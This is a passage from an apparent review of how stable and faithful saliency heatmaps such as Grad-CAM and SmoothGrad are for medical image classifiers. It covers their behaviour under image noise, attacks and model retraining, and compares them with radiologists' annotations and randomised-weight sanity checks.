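Here $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the two processed heatmaps, $M$ is their average, and $i$ runs over the pixels. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that don't overlap. This measure can be lenient. Without the neighbourhood step, the formula gives 0.96 for the earlier example with six lung zones, even though the hottest zone moved from the right lung to the left.

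### Accuracy holds and the heatmap changes

The clearest case is ConvNeXt on the skin photographs. When the researchers reduced the contrast, its accuracy stayed at 0.93, but the structural similarity (SSIM) between its Grad-CAM heatmaps before and after the change averaged only 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one photograph in six scored below 0.41.

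The table gives the accuracy of each convolutional network on the skin photographs, followed by the average SSIM of its Grad-CAM heatmaps.

| Network | Original accuracy | Reduced contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.91 | 0.90, SSIM 0.92 | 0.77, SSIM 0.71 | 0.73, SSIM 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.92 | 0.91, SSIM 0.92 | 0.74, SSIM 0.64 | 0.75, SSIM 0.64 |
| VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.91, SSIM 0.86 | 0.73, SSIM 0.60 | 0.72, SSIM 0.55 |
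| ConvNeXt | 0.93 | 0.93, SSIM 0.60 | 0.83, SSIM 0.45 | 0.75, SSIM 0.38 |

The same loss of contrast had little effect on the heatmaps of ResNet50 and DenseNet121. ResNet50's heatmaps were even more stable on the retinal scans, with an SSIM of 0.96, and its accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. So reduced contrast doesn't always make Grad-CAM unstable, and a developer who tested only ResNet50 might reasonably conclude that it was safe.

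The mathematics suggests one reason for the difference. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 have constant Grad-CAM weights, while ConvNeXt normally has a normalisation step before its last layer, which lets the weights vary with the image. This explanation fits the results on the skin photographs. It also fits those on the chest X-rays, where ConvNeXt had the least stable Grad-CAM heatmaps under all three kinds of noise. But it doesn't fit VGG16, whose weights can change abruptly and whose heatmaps on the X-rays were still the most stable under reduced contrast and JPEG compression. With only four networks to compare, the explanation is still a guess.

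Switching from Grad-CAM to SmoothGrad reverses the order of the networks. Under reduced contrast on the skin photographs, SmoothGrad's SSIM was 0.82 for ConvNeXt, 0.77 for VGG16, 0.62 for ResNet50 and 0.60 for DenseNet121. ConvNeXt, which had the least stable heatmaps by Grad-CAM, had the most stable by SmoothGrad. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found a similar reversal when they retrained networks on chest X-rays. They argue that a claim of stability means little unless it names the explanation method.

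Accuracy is also a poor guide to which kind of noise will change a heatmap. For VGG16 on the chest X-rays, reduced contrast lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.93 but left the Grad-CAM heatmaps fairly similar, with an SSIM of 0.89. JPEG compression left accuracy no worse, at 0.96, but lowered SSIM to 0.64. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would worry about reduced contrast and overlook the compression.

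### Images whose diagnosis changed

JPEG compression and speckle noise lowered accuracy on the skin photographs to between 0.72 and 0.83, including for the transformers. Many photographs therefore got a new diagnosis, and a heatmap for a new diagnosis ought to look different. Repetto and colleagues applied the noise to every test image and don't report leaving out those whose diagnosis changed, so their averages combine heatmaps that changed because the diagnosis did with heatmaps that changed even though the diagnosis stayed the same.

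The published accuracies allow a rough check. If a network is right on 93% of the original photographs and 83% of the compressed ones, it must be right both times on at least 76% of them (0.93 + 0.83 − 1), so its diagnosis for those photographs didn't change. Even if every other photograph had an SSIM of 0, the average SSIM for those photographs could be at most the overall average divided by 0.76.

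For ConvNeXt under JPEG compression, this gives at most 0.45/0.76, or about 0.59, so changed diagnoses can't fully explain the instability. The same calculation gives at most 0.70 for ConvNeXt under reduced contrast and for VGG16 on compressed chest X-rays. But for ResNet50 on compressed skin photographs, the limit is above 1, so all the change in those heatmaps could in principle come from photographs whose diagnosis changed.

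Researchers can avoid the problem by filtering the images. Elangovan and Ting kept only the X-rays that all three of their networks classified correctly at both stages of training, which left 2,430 of 3,354. However, the remaining images are probably the easier ones. Heatmaps could be less stable for scans that are hard to read, and doctors are most likely to want an explanation for those scans. Reporting results separately for the kept and excluded X-rays would solve this.

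### The most stable method depends on the measure

The next table shows all eight methods on one network (ResNet50) with one kind of noise (JPEG compression of the skin photographs). The rank on each measure is in brackets.

| Method | Spatial agreement | SSIM | $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 (1) | 0.78 (1) | 25.9 (6) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.77 (2) | 0.61 (4) | 9.6 (1) |
| Saliency | 0.76 (3) | 0.25 (6) | 18.5 (5) |
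| Grad-CAM | 0.74 (4) | 0.71 (2) | 32.7 (7) |
| FinerCAM | 0.70 (5) | 0.69 (3) | 33.9 (8) |
| Input × Gradient | 0.64 (6) | 0.20 (8) | 18.1 (4) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 (7) | 0.22 (7) | 17.4 (3) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 (8) | 0.42 (5) | 12.1 (2) |

DeepLIFT is the least stable method by spatial agreement and the second most stable by $\ell_2$ distance. A developer who wanted to recommend one of these methods could almost always find a measure on which it scores well.

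The $\ell_2$ distance is the least suitable measure for comparing methods, because it depends on how much of the image a method colours. Suppose a heatmap consists of 50 bright pixels with a value of 1, and after compression all 50 are somewhere else. The distance is $\sqrt{100}$, or 10. The distance is also 10 if a heatmap covers 10,000 pixels and each value changes by 0.1, while the coloured patch stays where it was. A doctor would see a completely new explanation in the first case and hardly any change in the second. Grad-CAM and its variants colour large patches, so they tend to do badly on this measure even when the patch doesn't move.

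The choice of measure affects the paper's conclusions. In its closing remarks, SmoothGrad is ranked the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, but in its appendix, Grad-CAM++ is ranked first for natural noise. For the transformers, AttnLRP mostly did better on SSIM and LibraGrad on spatial agreement. With DeiT on compressed skin photographs, AttnLRP scored 0.63 on SSIM and LibraGrad only 0.33, but on spatial agreement AttnLRP scored 0.65 and LibraGrad 0.71.

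DeepLIFT and Input × Gradient have the same results on ConvNeXt, to two decimals, for every collection and every kind of noise. DeepLIFT needs a rule for each type of unit in a network, and software without the rule for ConvNeXt's units can multiply the gradient by the input instead, as Input × Gradient does. If that happened here, the researchers tested seven methods on ConvNeXt rather than eight.

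### What two runs on the same image would score

SmoothGrad's heatmaps changed by about the same amount whether the noise was mild or severe, which is strange. For ResNet50 on the skin photographs, SSIM was 0.62 under reduced contrast, 0.61 under JPEG compression and 0.61 under speckle noise, while accuracy was 0.90, 0.77 and 0.73 respectively. On the chest X-rays, SSIM again stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 while accuracy went from 0.94 to 0.64.

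The most likely reason is that most of the change comes from SmoothGrad's own variation between runs. If two runs on the same photograph scored 0.62, compression would have added almost nothing. Repetto and colleagues do not report this rerun, which would be easy to do. Without it, nobody can tell whether SmoothGrad on ResNet50 is moderately or barely sensitive to ordinary noise. Either way, a doctor who opens the file twice would see the variation.

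The ConvNeXt result doesn't have this problem, since Grad-CAM would score exactly 1 on a rerun.

Researchers also need to know what SSIM score to expect from two unrelated heatmaps, because it isn't 0. In a brain MRI study, *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques*, Hassan, Hathah and colleagues (2026) replaced all the weights of a trained network with random numbers and compared the Grad-CAM heatmaps from before and after on 200 scans. The average rank correlation was close to zero, as it should be for unrelated heatmaps, but SSIM still averaged 0.24 for scans without a tumour and 0.33 for scans with one.

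On that scale, ConvNeXt's 0.60 is a little under halfway from unrelated heatmaps to identical ones, which is worse than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is only approximate because the brain scans and the network were different. In the same test, individual rank correlations had a standard deviation of more than 0.4. A coarse heatmap has few independent cells, so a single pair of heatmaps can agree or disagree strongly by chance, and a doctor's impression from one or two examples is very weak evidence.

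Two unrelated heatmaps would probably score even higher on spatial agreement. On the chest X-rays with speckle noise, Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and DeepLIFT scored between 0.56 and 0.64 on this measure for every convolutional network, although SSIM was as low as 0.18. Unrelated pixel-level maps may also score about 0.6. Comparing heatmaps from two different patients could test this.

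### Ordinary noise compared with attacks

Repetto and colleagues call their attacks a worst case, and the attacks did change the Grad-CAM heatmaps most. On the skin photographs, the SSIM for ConvNeXt fell to 0.33 under attack, compared with 0.38 under speckle noise and 0.60 under reduced contrast. The gap between attack and reduced contrast was wider for ResNet50, which had an SSIM of 0.53 under attack and 0.92 under reduced contrast. Results from attacks therefore overstate how much these heatmaps change in everyday use.

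The order is reversed for AttnLRP, whose heatmaps changed more under reduced contrast than under attack. For the transformer ViT on the skin photographs, their SSIM was 0.95 under attack and 0.87 under reduced contrast, which left accuracy almost unchanged at 0.92. On the retinal scans, the figures were 1.00 and 0.88. The attack could change each pixel only slightly, whereas a loss of contrast can change pixels much more, so an explanation that is stable under attack may still be sensitive to ordinary image degradation.

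### Malaria in blood smears

Kanamugire and Djoumessi tested images of single blood cells, which a microscopist would examine for malaria parasites. They used three kinds of noise at six levels each:

- Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount, with a standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.50.
- Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, affecting from 1% to 30% of the image.
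- Blur, with a window from 3 to 21 pixels wide.

One study measured the accuracy and confidence of three convolutional networks on images of 50 infected and 50 healthy cells, all of which the networks had classified correctly before noise was added. It also calculated the rank correlation between the Grad-CAM heatmaps of the clean and noisy images. The correlation was above 0.9 under mild noise and fell as the noise increased. With Gaussian noise of 0.05, the heatmap still marked the same part of the cell, but more faintly and over a wider area. At 0.50, it had moved well away from that part. Severe blur changed the heatmaps less, probably because they depend on the coarse shape of the parasite rather than on fine texture.

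The study's results are encouraging for mild noise, but the high correlations may partly reflect the choice of images. The parasite is usually near the centre of the picture, and a heatmap that always marked the centre would also have a high rank correlation.

According to the abstract, explanations become unreliable at noise levels plausible in a clinic "even when predictions remain accurate". The results section, however, states that the stability of the heatmaps closely follows the model's confidence and that the two get worse together. This difference matters to clinicians because a falling confidence score would warn them that the heatmap is failing, but nothing on the screen would warn them if the heatmap failed while the model stayed confident.

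A diagnosis can stay steady while its heatmap changes if confidence falls before accuracy does. With 5% salt-and-pepper noise, EfficientNet-B0 still classified all 100 cells correctly, but its average confidence dropped from 0.965 to 0.870. The heatmap may already be changing at that point. This is less likely with Gaussian noise, which reduces accuracy sooner. Even the best network misclassified 4 of the 100 cells at the lowest level, and ResNet-18 misclassified 10 at a standard deviation of 0.10.

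Under heavy noise, a network's confidence gives little warning that its answers are wrong. The fourth network, a vision transformer, was right on only 57% of cells at the highest level of Gaussian noise, but its average confidence was 0.826. The study defines confidence as the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, but this figure can't have been calculated that way. With two possible answers, a cell that the network gets wrong contributes less than 0.5, so the average could not exceed 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.79. The figure more likely records the confidence in whichever answer the network gave, which would mean that its average confidence was high even though it got 43% of the cells wrong.

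Kanamugire and Djoumessi recommend having a person review an image whenever the model's confidence is low or the image is noisy, rather than relying on the heatmap as a second check. The transformer's result is a good reason to measure noise as well as confidence.

### Very slight noise, dates and logos

*CAMEO* (2026), a project on diagnosing skin conditions, used far weaker noise. It added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels, to 3,000 training images, three times each. The Grad-CAM heatmaps had an average SSIM of 0.758, but the spread is more useful to a clinician. SSIM fell below 0.7, the cut-off the project had chosen for an unstable explanation, for 744 images (24.8%).

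A different cut-off would give a different share of unstable images. A model has also seen its training images many times, so new patients' images might be unstable more often. Still, most people cannot see noise this slight, and photographs from any clinic probably vary at least as much.

Some explanations hardly change when noise is added to an image. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tests concept-based explanations on retinal photographs. These explanations relate a model's output to named features such as lesions or blood vessels. The study added a date or a hospital-style logo to each photograph and measured how much the explanations before and after overlapped, using intersection over union (IoU), where 1.00 means complete overlap. With a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together), the overlap for lesions was 1.00 on two collections after the logo was added. With MedSAM,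 a model that outlines structures in medical images, the overlap for blood vessels was 0.66 to 0.72 after the date was added, but only 0.25 to 0.43 after the logo was added.

The perfect scores are evidence only of stability. The sharp drop for blood vessels is easier to interpret, because a logo in the corner does not change where the vessels are.

### How realistic the noise is

Di Salvo and colleagues defined five levels of severity for each kind of noise in each collection. In one collection, brightness might rise by a factor of 1.1 at the lowest level and 1.9 at the highest. They chose the kinds and levels of noise by reviewing earlier research, not by measuring how much images vary in hospitals. Repetto and colleagues used the software's default settings and don't state a level, so a reader can't tell whether the JPEG compression that lowered ConvNeXt's score from 0.93 to 0.83 is routine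 in a dermatology clinic or close to the worst file anyone would send.

Di Salvo and colleagues found that their noise lowered ResNet50's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) from 75.4% to 56.2% over all twelve MedMNIST collections. A hospital that lost 19 points of accuracy to everyday noise would quickly notice and stop using the model. Either severe noise is rare in practice or these networks are unfit for use. In both cases, mild noise matters more for explanations.

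Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, applied random amounts of noise to images of colorectal tissue and estimated how often the model's answer stayed correct. ResNet-18 was right on 90.68% of the original images, but only about 40% of the time under motion blur and 66% under defocus. The larger ResNet-50 did no better on motion blur. The study measured only predictions. Anyone testing heatmaps on the same motion-blurred images would have to discard more than half of them to see whether the explanation changed while the diagnosis stayed correct.

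A better scale would use quantities a hospital can measure, such as radiation dose and rotation, which the FDA researchers vary. Researchers could also record the contrast and compression of a few thousand images from a hospital's archive and reproduce that range. They could then report how many heatmaps change at the noise level of a typical patient's image.

Image size matters too. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticises MedMNIST-C for relying on low-resolution images and offers a set of seven kinds of noise on higher-resolution ones. Small images are realistic in themselves, since many medical networks take 224 × 224 pixels as input. The problem is that MedMNIST-C adds noise after shrinking the image, whereas in a hospital the noise enters a large image that software then shrinks.

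Shrinking a chest X-ray from 2,000 pixels wide to 224 can average about 80 original pixels into each new one, which reduces independent random noise by a factor of about 9. Speckle that researchers add after shrinking isn't averaged this way, so it corresponds to noise about nine times as strong in the original. JPEG compression has a similar problem. It works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, whose edges can become visible. Each block covers 1/28 of the small image's width, but in the full X-ray it covers only 1/250 and nearly disappears when the image is shrunk.

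The benchmark therefore probably overstates how much compression and speckle would change the heatmaps at a given setting. This objection applies less to the ConvNeXt result on skin photographs, which involved reduced contrast, because shrinking an image doesn't restore its contrast. Someone could settle the matter by adding the noise to full-size images, shrinking them, and repeating the comparison.

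## Audits of heatmaps against expert annotations and retrained models

Adding noise to an image can show that a heatmap moves, but not whether it marked the right place before the noise was added, or whether it depends on the model at all. Researchers check the location by comparing heatmaps with outlines drawn by radiologists. They check whether a heatmap depends on the model by scrambling or retraining the network and seeing if the heatmap changes.

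Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps with both expert annotations and retrained models in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Their 2020 preprint, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, gives detailed figures. They trained two standard networks, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, on public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (10,675 images) and one for pneumonia (14,863 images). They then put eight heatmap methods through tests of localisation, weight randomisation, repeatability and reproducibility, and every method failed at least one test.

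The methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, smoothed Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM (which combines the previous two), and XRAI. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but scores regions instead of single pixels.

### Heatmaps and a fixed drawing

To test localisation, Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's score as a guess about whether the pixel lies inside the experts' annotation. Pixels scoring above a cut-off count as marked. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the annotation, and recall is the share of the annotated area that is marked. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises all the cut-offs in one number, which is 1 for a perfect heatmap. Random pixel scores would give an AUPRC of roughly the fraction of the image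 that the annotation covers, so AUPRC tends to be lower for a thin pneumothorax than for a large box around a pneumonia.

| What marked the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best heatmap | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst heatmap | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' annotations for other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

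The third row gives the results for a single picture of where the disease usually appears, used for every patient. Only XRAI beat this picture, and on the pneumothorax X-rays Grad-CAM was not statistically different from it. A doctor looking for a pneumothorax would have done about as well with the fixed picture as with a Grad-CAM heatmap of the patient.

Even XRAI was inconsistent. Its score for pneumothorax had a standard deviation of 0.240, larger than its mean, so it must have marked the pneumothorax well on a few X-rays and hardly at all on many others.

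Arun and colleagues recommend that developers who want to locate an abnormality train a network to do so. They used U-Net, which draws outlines, and RetinaNet, which draws boxes. This is sensible advice, but a second network's outline doesn't explain how the first network reached its diagnosis. If a classifier relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, U-Net would still outline the air, and the screen would show a correct location next to a diagnosis reached for a bad reason. Arun and colleagues also acknowledge that much of a chest tube can lie outside the annotated area, so a heatmap that accurately showed the classifier's reliance on the tube would get a low score.

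### Heatmaps and radiologists

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heatmaps with radiologists, setting what Elangovan and Ting describe as the first human benchmark for chest X-ray heatmaps. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and Saporta and colleagues measured how well their outlines and the heatmaps from seven methods matched the first set.

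Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven heatmap methods but worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its intersection over union (IoU) with the reference outlines was 24.0% lower than theirs. Its hit rate, the share of X-rays on which the hottest point fell inside the outline, was 29.4% lower.

The heatmaps did worst on findings that were small or complex in shape. For lung lesions, their IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists'. When a disease appeared in several places, the heatmap often merged the affected areas into one large patch, which widened the gap in hit rate but not in IoU. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a likely reason. The researchers mention a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so on an X-ray about 40 cm wide, each cell would be almost 3 cm across, wider than many lung nodules.

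A network could classify images accurately and still produce poor heatmaps. It detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the heatmap fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

One exception was consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), for which Grad-CAM's IoU was 128.1% higher than the radiologists'. Since IoU can't exceed 1, the radiologists' IoU must have been below about 0.44. Experts evidently disagree about where a consolidation ends, so a low IoU for such a finding may reflect differences in how experts draw the outlines more than flaws in the heatmap. On hit rate, which doesn't depend on exact borders, Grad-CAM had no significant advantage for any finding.

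### Later comparisons with experts

Both audits used network designs from 2017 or earlier. Later results vary too widely for a single figure to summarize heatmap accuracy well.

Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, asked a radiologist to rate 150 heatmaps of breast, lung and knee scans without knowing which model had produced them. Each scan has many slices, so a heatmap has to mark the right slice as well as the right spot. Grad-CAM on a convolutional network marked a slice with the lesion in 37 of 150 cases and never marked the core of the lesion. Attention maps, which show how much information a transformer takes from each part of the scan, marked the right slice in 136 cases and the core in 57.

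That is a large improvement, but the better method was also used on a more accurate model. On the knee scans, where Grad-CAM found the right slice in none of 50 cases, the convolutional network had an AUC of 0.69 and the transformer 0.85. Some of the bad heatmaps may have correctly shown what a weak classifier was relying on. Even the attention maps missed the core of the lesion in 93 of 150 cases, including 47 of the 50 knee cases.

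Two other projects report much better results for Grad-CAM. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between its heatmaps and radiologists' outlines on 912 images. This equals the radiologists' best result in the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues (for an enlarged heart), which is surprising for such a coarse method. The study reports only three to five lesions that the heatmaps missed or marked too faintly, mostly nodules under 3 mm or with low contrast. But it also reports a hit rate of 0.91, so the hottest point was outside the lesion on about 82 images.

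In *PulmoX-Net*, a model for chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and found that 95 at least partly covered the expected region. A large patch of colour can do this quite easily, and all 100 heatmaps came from correct predictions. The clinicians also found that 9 of the heatmaps highlighted image artefacts.

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a project on muscle disease, seven radiologists looked at five heatmaps, and none agreed that the marks were specific.

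### Heatmaps from a network with random weights

A heatmap could match an expert's outline without depending on the model. Lungs look much alike from one patient to the next, and a method that just coloured dense areas of the image would often mark a pneumonia. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compares the heatmaps before and after. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned about the disease, so if the heatmap looks the same, the pattern came from the image.

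They also proposed a version with random labels. If researchers shuffle the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans, a network can still memorise them, but it can't learn anything true about disease. An explanation that looks the same for this network and one trained on the correct diagnoses does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

To set a threshold for the randomisation test, Arun and colleagues took 50 random pairs of heatmaps from the trained network, each pair showing two different X-rays, and averaged the structural similarity (SSIM) within the pairs. A method passed if scrambling the whole network changed its heatmaps at least as much as switching to another image would. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same four criteria to models for bones and joints. The table shows the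 randomisation results for methods both groups tested.

| Method | Pneumothorax X-rays | Pneumonia X-rays | Bone and joint images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plain gradient | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| XRAI | Fail | Fail | Pass |

XRAI, the best method at localisation, failed on both sets of chest X-rays, which casts some doubt on its localisation scores. XRAI divides an image into regions by their visible content before it scores them, so some of its success may come from following the anatomy. Venkatesh and colleagues also found that no method met all four criteria on their images.

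Grad-CAM passed every time, but this shows only that its heatmaps depend on the model's weights. The same heatmaps were no better than a fixed drawing at finding a pneumothorax.

Arun and colleagues also combined the two tests by checking how well the scrambled networks' heatmaps located pneumonia. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients did significantly better than they had with the trained network. For Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, training made no significant difference. These four methods probably get most of their score on this task from the appearance of the X-ray rather than from what the network has learned.

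Whether a method passes also depends on how researchers measure the similarity between heatmaps. Guided backpropagation passed Arun and colleagues' test on both collections, though other researchers have found that its heatmaps look much the same after the model's weights are scrambled. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that Adebayo and colleagues already had this problem, as some measures registered a change between heatmaps that looked very similar to the eye. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a clear pass for Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, where the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

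Part of that difference may arise because the 2021 study left out the step in which Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by the change in the pixel's value. That step leaves a faint copy of the X-ray in every heatmap, whatever the weights are. Switching to rank correlation doesn't always improve a method's result, though. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) used it on pneumonia X-rays, and of five methods, only Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed a great deal.

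### Deciding whether the model or the heatmap is wrong

When a heatmap misses a tumour, comparing it with an expert's outline can't show whether the heatmap method or the model caused the error. Saporta and colleagues say they couldn't tell which caused their results.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography, includes controls that can separate the possibilities:

- A filter with no classifier marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings. If heatmaps do worse on dense breasts by a wider margin than the filter does, the image alone doesn't explain the difference.
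- Software fills in the lesion with tissue copied from around it, and then does the same to regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If the classifier's score falls more for the lesion, the classifier was using it.
- Software removes the highest-scoring pixels in one test and the lowest-scoring pixels in another. With a faithful heatmap, removing the highest-scoring pixels should lower the classifier's score more.

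A heatmap that misses the lesion is wrong if filling in the lesion makes the classifier's score drop sharply. If the score hardly changes, the heatmap may be faithful to the classifier, and the classifier is at fault.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that the results of these checks depend on how many pixels the software removes at a time and what it replaces them with.

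Zhang and colleagues calculated their prediction–saliency correlation by making small changes to whole images rather than removing anything. Some changes were designed to alter the prediction and others to alter the heatmap. They tested seven methods, using 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. On the X-rays, the highest correlation for any method was 0.25 when the changes targeted the prediction and 0.12 when they targeted the heatmap. A correlation of 0.25 means that changes in the prediction account for only about 6% of the variation in how much the heatmap changed.

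The commercial prototype's heatmaps stayed the same while its AUC fell by 8.6%. Zhang and colleagues couldn't say why the heatmaps failed to respond, because they had no access to the prototype's internal design. A radiologist using the product would have had very little warning. Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of X-rays and identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time. If their task was to pick the altered image from each pair, they would have scored 50% by guessing.

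Deliberate changes like these don't show how often a heatmap goes wrong in ordinary use, but they are still a fair test of fidelity.

### Two networks trained on the same images

Developers retrain their models when they get new data, and each retraining can produce a network that is equally accurate but works differently inside. Arun and colleagues trained InceptionV3 twice with different random starting values and compared the two networks' heatmaps of the same X-rays to measure what they call repeatability. They also compared InceptionV3's heatmaps with DenseNet121's to measure what they call reproducibility.

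On the pneumothorax X-rays, the average SSIM between heatmaps from the two InceptionV3 networks ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. On the pneumonia X-rays, it ranged from 0.270 to 0.836 for the same two methods. Heatmaps from the two different designs mostly agreed even less, with an SSIM of 0.169 for the plain gradient on the pneumothorax X-rays.

A method needed an SSIM above 0.5, the middle of the scale, to pass the easier version of this test. Unrelated heatmaps averaged 0.24 to 0.33 in the brain MRI experiment by Hassan and colleagues. Compared with those scores, SmoothGrad's 0.176 looks like no agreement at all, although some of the difference comes from its random noise. XRAI's high scores may overstate agreement, because if its regions follow the visible anatomy, two XRAI heatmaps of one X-ray will share many borders whichever network produced them.

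The harder version compared the heatmaps with two separately trained U-Nets, whose outlines had an SSIM of 0.976 with each other. This comparison is rather unfair because both U-Nets learned to copy the same experts' outlines, and most of the image is blank in both.

Two networks may rely on different signs of the same disease, so it isn't obvious that their heatmaps should agree. Arun and colleagues accept that nothing requires explanations to match across models, but they consider some agreement desirable. Agreement matters to a doctor who sees a different region marked on the same patient's X-ray after the hospital installs an update.

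How much heatmaps change depends on what differs between the networks. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the optic nerve, using four designs and five splits of the training data. They applied nine heatmap methods and found some agreement between networks of the same design, but clear differences between methods. The heatmaps also matched medical criteria poorly. Doctors look for damage in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but the background outside the disc was among the regions most often ranked as most important.

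### Choosing a method can reverse the result

Developers also have to choose among methods that may disagree about the same network. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, cited by Elangovan and Ting, 84% of practitioners had seen conflicting explanations of a single prediction.

Some of the conflicts are minor. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a project on signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, found that Grad-CAM and XRAI usually marked similar regions, though the regions sometimes differed in extent. But rankings of the methods are unreliable. Saporta and colleagues' results favor Grad-CAM, yet it scored close to zero in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, which measured how well each method picked out the parts of a brain MRI that a network needed for its classification. ScoreCAM, a related method, came first with 0.084, which is also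 very low.

Elangovan and Ting examined claims about heatmap stability by fine-tuning networks, a common way to build medical models, without adding noise. They started with three networks already trained on everyday photographs. In the first stage, they kept most of the weights fixed and trained only the last part of each network to sort chest X-rays into five classes. In the second, they let the deeper layers change as well. They then compared each network's heatmaps from the two stages on 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly both times.

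They used two methods related to Grad-CAM. LayerCAM gives every cell of a grid its own weight. Grad-CAM++ gives each grid one weight, as Grad-CAM does, but calculates it with a more elaborate formula. The table shows the IoU between the marked regions at the two stages and the correlation between the full heatmaps.

| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
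|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

By IoU, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. The difference is largest for COVID-19, where InceptionV3's IoU is 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the combination of model and explanation method. They call the change in ranking a complete reversal, which is a bit strong, because ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods.

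Their own correlation figures show that the problem is worse than they say. By correlation, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network with both methods, and the other two networks swap places between methods in the opposite direction. Researchers who call a network stable therefore need to name the measure as well as the method.

One of three objections Elangovan and Ting answer is that a developer could choose the best method for the task and test only that. They reply that there are no agreed criteria for choosing, and that Grad-CAM is popular in medical imaging mostly by convention. But the objection is partly right. If a product shows only LayerCAM heatmaps, its users need to know how stable those are, and Grad-CAM++ is irrelevant to them. Elangovan and Ting allow for this by accepting results from one method if the developer limits its claims to that method. They want regulators to hold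 developers to the method they tested and require a new validation if it changes.

Elangovan and Ting argue that unstable explanations matter even when the predictions stay accurate, because clinicians lose trust when the heatmap marks a different region for no visible reason. This argument works well for products that present heatmaps as reasons for their predictions, but it is weaker for products that show no explanation.

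The last objection is that different methods measure different things, so disagreement is normal and even informative. The researchers largely agree, and argue that this is why one method can't support a general claim. But a doctor with two conflicting heatmaps still has no rule for choosing between them.

Their advice to developers is more doubtful. When several networks predict equally well, they recommend choosing one like DenseNet201, whose IoU barely depended on the method. All three networks had an AUC above 0.99, but DenseNet201 classified 93.6% of the test X-rays correctly, compared with 97.3% for each of the others. On 3,354 X-rays, that is about 215 errors instead of 91.

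## Tests across hospitals, scanners and image artefacts

A distribution shift can be harder to notice than noise, because it changes many patients' images in the same way. A radiologist may notice an unusual heatmap if one X-ray in twenty is grainy, but if a hospital's machine leaves a bright border on every X-ray, the border may affect every heatmap and none will stand out. Averaging over more patients doesn't remove the error, because errors in the same direction don't cancel.

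Shifts are also harder to test than added noise. Researchers can compare a noisy image with its clean copy, but a patient at a new hospital rarely has a second X-ray from the old hospital's machine. Researchers therefore look for signs that the model relies on something other than disease, or edit an image and see how the output changes.

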